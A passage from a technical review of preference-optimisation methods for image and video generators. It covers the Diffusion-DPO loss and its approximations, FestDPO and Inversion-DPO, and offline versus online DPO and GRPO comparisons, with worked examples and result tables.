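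The policy generalised beyond its training prompts. After training on pictures of two to four objects, it drew five or six correctly 48% of the time, up from 13%. Later methods have little room to improve GenEval scores. *Curriculum Group Policy Optimization* (2026), which changes how the training program samples prompts, reports a score of 0.96, against 0.94 for Flow-GRPO. *Neighbor GRPO* keeps the deterministic sampler, so it doesn't need the conversion.

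### The Diffusion-DPO loss

Wallace and colleagues adapted DPO to diffusion models in 2023 and called the result Diffusion-DPO. Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Towards General Preference Alignment*, set out the derivation. Like DPOK, it replaces the KL divergence between images with the larger one between whole paths. Rearranging the formula for the best policy then gives the reward of a finished image as

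r(x, z₀) = β E[log (π(path | x) / π_ref(path | x))] + β log Z(x),

where π_ref is the reference model and the average is over the paths by which the policy could have reached z₀. As in ordinary DPO, β log Z(x) cancels. The remaining log-ratio is a sum over denoising steps, each of which is easy to compute for a known path.

Preference datasets contain only finished images, and working out the path by which the policy would have reached a given image is intractable. Diffusion-DPO therefore constructs a path by adding noise to the image, as in ordinary training. It also samples one step at random and multiplies that step's log-ratio by T, instead of summing the log-ratios of all T steps.

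The log-ratio for a single step comes down to a difference in denoising errors. Let

δ(z) = ‖ε − ε̂_ref(z_t)‖² − ‖ε − ε̂(z_t)‖²,

which is positive when the policy predicts the added noise better than the reference model does. For a preferred image z⁺ and a rejected image z⁻, the loss is

L = −E[log σ(βTω_t (δ(z⁺) − δ(z⁻)))],

where ω_t is a weight for step t. Training makes the policy better at denoising preferred images than rejected ones, measured against the reference model.

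Suppose that βTω_t is 1,000 and the reference model has an error of 0.100 on both images. If the policy's errors are 0.099 on the preferred image and 0.101 on the rejected one, the difference in δ is 0.002, the predicted probability of the recorded preference is 0.88, and the loss is 0.13. The loss is also 0.13 if the errors are 0.103 and 0.105, even though the policy is then worse than the reference model at denoising both images. Diffusion-DPO therefore allows a counterpart to likelihood displacement.

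### What remains of the exact link

| Quantity in the exact derivation | Substitute in Diffusion-DPO | Status |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence between images | KL divergence between paths | Upper bound |
| Paths the policy would have taken | Noise added to the finished image | Approximation |
| Loss on the whole path | Average loss on single steps | Upper bound |
| Log-ratio for one step | Difference in squared errors | Exact for normal distributions with equal variance, given the right weights |

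The bound in the third row comes from Jensen's inequality and can be loose. Suppose a path has two steps, with gaps of 3 and −1 after multiplication by T. The gap for the whole path is their average, 1, which gives a loss of 0.31, while the two single-step losses average 0.68. Training on single steps therefore pushes each step to agree with the label, even when the path as a whole already does.

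Diffusion-DPO keeps the Bradley–Terry form and the comparison with a reference model, but even with unlimited data and an unrestricted policy, the policy that minimises its loss is not guaranteed to be the best policy for any β. The usual values of β also don't carry over. Hu and colleagues set it to 5,000, while 0.1 is typical for language models.

Some researchers have tried to replace the weakest approximations. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Inversion-DPO*, run a deterministic sampler backwards from the finished image to recover the path that would have produced it. They report that training converges more than twice as fast as with Diffusion-DPO. The recovered path is also approximate, because the method assumes that the network predicts nearly the same noise at neighbouring steps.

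*FestDPO* (Lee, Sim and colleagues, 2026) directly estimates the probability of the finished image for generators that need only a few steps. The method draws many samples from the policy and the reference model, and treats an image as likely if many samples resemble it. As the number of samples grows and the definition of resemblance narrows, the loss converges to the exact DPO loss. In a one-dimensional test, the trained generators came within about 0.003 nats of the best policy.

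The number of samples needed grows very fast with dimension. If points count as similar when they are within about 0.1 of each other, the share of space similar to a given point is roughly 0.1 in one dimension but 10⁻¹⁰ in ten. Lee and colleagues therefore compare images by features from a pretrained network instead of by pixels, so the guarantee no longer applies directly to the images. Even so, in a study with 80 prompts, people rated FestDPO's images above those from two other preference methods.

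### Offline and online DPO on Pick-a-Pic

Diffusion-DPO training usually uses Pick-a-Pic, a public dataset of more than 500,000 examples. Website users typed prompts, compared pairs of generated images, and chose the better one or declared a tie. Image training often uses far more pairs than the language experiments described earlier. In *Arena as Offline Reward*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train for 2,000 steps with 2,048 pairs per step. The total is about 4.1 million pairs, which requires several passes over the dataset.

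They also get more information from each label by taking into account which model made each image. If the two models are equally good, the method estimates a moderate difference in quality between the winning and losing images. The estimate is larger if the winner came from a much better model and smaller if it came from a much worse one. This estimate is used as a margin in the Diffusion-DPO loss. They report a win rate of 79.0% against the original Stable Diffusion 1.5.

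Hu and colleagues compared offline and online DPO on the same model. For offline DPO, the model was trained on people's choices in Pick-a-Pic. For online DPO, the policy generated eight images per prompt, five automated scorers ranked them, and the images with the best and worst average ranks formed a pair. The table gives the share of test prompts on which each scorer rated the trained model's image higher than the original model's.

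| Scorer | Offline fine-tuning on preferred images | Offline DPO | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 73.4% | 73.3% | 77.4% |
| HPSv2 | 80.7% | 69.8% | 82.5% |
| CLIP | 56.3% | 57.1% | 60.0% |
| ImageReward | 74.9% | 61.7% | 81.0% |
| Aesthetic Score | 71.7% | 63.4% | 73.4% |
| Average | 71.4% | 65.1% | 74.8% |

Online DPO did better on every scorer, but the comparison was biased in its favour. The scorers that graded the images had also labelled its training pairs, whereas offline DPO had learned from human judgements. Offline DPO's own best result was on PickScore, which was trained on Pick-a-Pic. Some of the 10-point difference in the averages therefore comes from the closer match between online DPO's training and the test, and the experiment cannot separate this effect from the benefit of fresh samples.

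Hu and colleagues write that fine-tuning on preferred images works less well than preference optimisation. Their results support this only for the online methods. Offline DPO scored lower than offline fine-tuning on four of the five measures, although the difference on PickScore was tiny. In this experiment, the rejected images in Pick-a-Pic added little or nothing useful.

Hu and colleagues' own method seeks a Nash equilibrium and compares the policy with both the reference model and the previous version of the policy. Its average win rate was 78.5%. It used the same scorers as online DPO for training and testing, so the comparison between the two is fairer.

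### DPO and GRPO on the same image model

*Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT* (Tong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared offline DPO with GRPO on Janus-Pro, an autoregressive generator, so both methods could use exact token probabilities. Both used the same 5,600 prompts, four images per prompt and the same reward models. For DPO, the starting model generated the images in advance, and the highest- and lowest-scoring images for each prompt formed a pair. With HPS as the reward model, computing time was 2.99 hours for DPO and 2.92 hours for GRPO.

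The training prompts came from T2I-CompBench, whose prompts describe complex scenes in detail. GenEval's short, formulaic prompts tested how well the training carried over.

| Reward in training | T2I-CompBench, DPO | T2I-CompBench, GRPO | GenEval, DPO | GenEval, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 38.6 | 38.6 | 78.0 | 78.0 |
| HPS | 53.9 | 50.5 | 77.3 | 79.2 |
| ImageReward | 55.7 | 49.8 | 77.7 | 79.3 |
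| UnifiedReward | 53.9 | 48.0 | 80.0 | 81.0 |
| T2I-CompBench's own measures | 57.8 | 50.0 | 78.9 | 79.4 |

DPO scored 3.4 to 7.8 points higher than GRPO on the kind of prompt DPO had trained on, while GRPO scored less than 2 points higher on GenEval. DPO's best result on T2I-CompBench came from training with the benchmark's own scoring tools as the reward, so it is weak evidence about image quality in general. The same pattern appeared with the other rewards, which did not overlap with the benchmark's scoring tools.

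More data reduced DPO's weakness on GenEval. With HPS as the reward, Tong and colleagues used two and then three times as many prompts, and therefore preference pairs. DPO's GenEval score rose from 77.3 to 78.9 and then 79.3, while GRPO's rose from 79.2 to 80.3 and then fell to 78.2. Choosing each DPO pair from eight images per prompt instead of four raised the T2I-CompBench score from 53.9 to 55.2, but choosing from 16 lowered it to 52.9, possibly because the extremes of a large group include more images that the reward model has misjudged.

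Results from flow models show the opposite. Liu and colleagues report that Flow-GRPO beat Flow-DPO, a version of DPO for flow models, by a large margin, and also beat the online version. The DPO loss for flow models uses approximations that Janus-Pro does not need, which may explain part of this difference. But the studies also used different tasks, rewards and training lengths, so they do not isolate the effect of the approximations.

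### Video

The same methods extend to video. Flow-DPO was developed to improve video generation with human feedback. *OP-GRPO* (2026) tests a version of GRPO that can reuse older samples, both on image generation and on Wan2.1, a video model with 1.4 billion parameters. Reusing samples is more valuable for video because each one takes much more computation to generate.

Rewards are also harder to design. Liu and colleagues note that a video has to be realistic, smooth and coherent over time, and that these goals can conflict. Programs that detect or track objects could check some of this automatically, but Liu and colleagues expect developers will also need better reward models.
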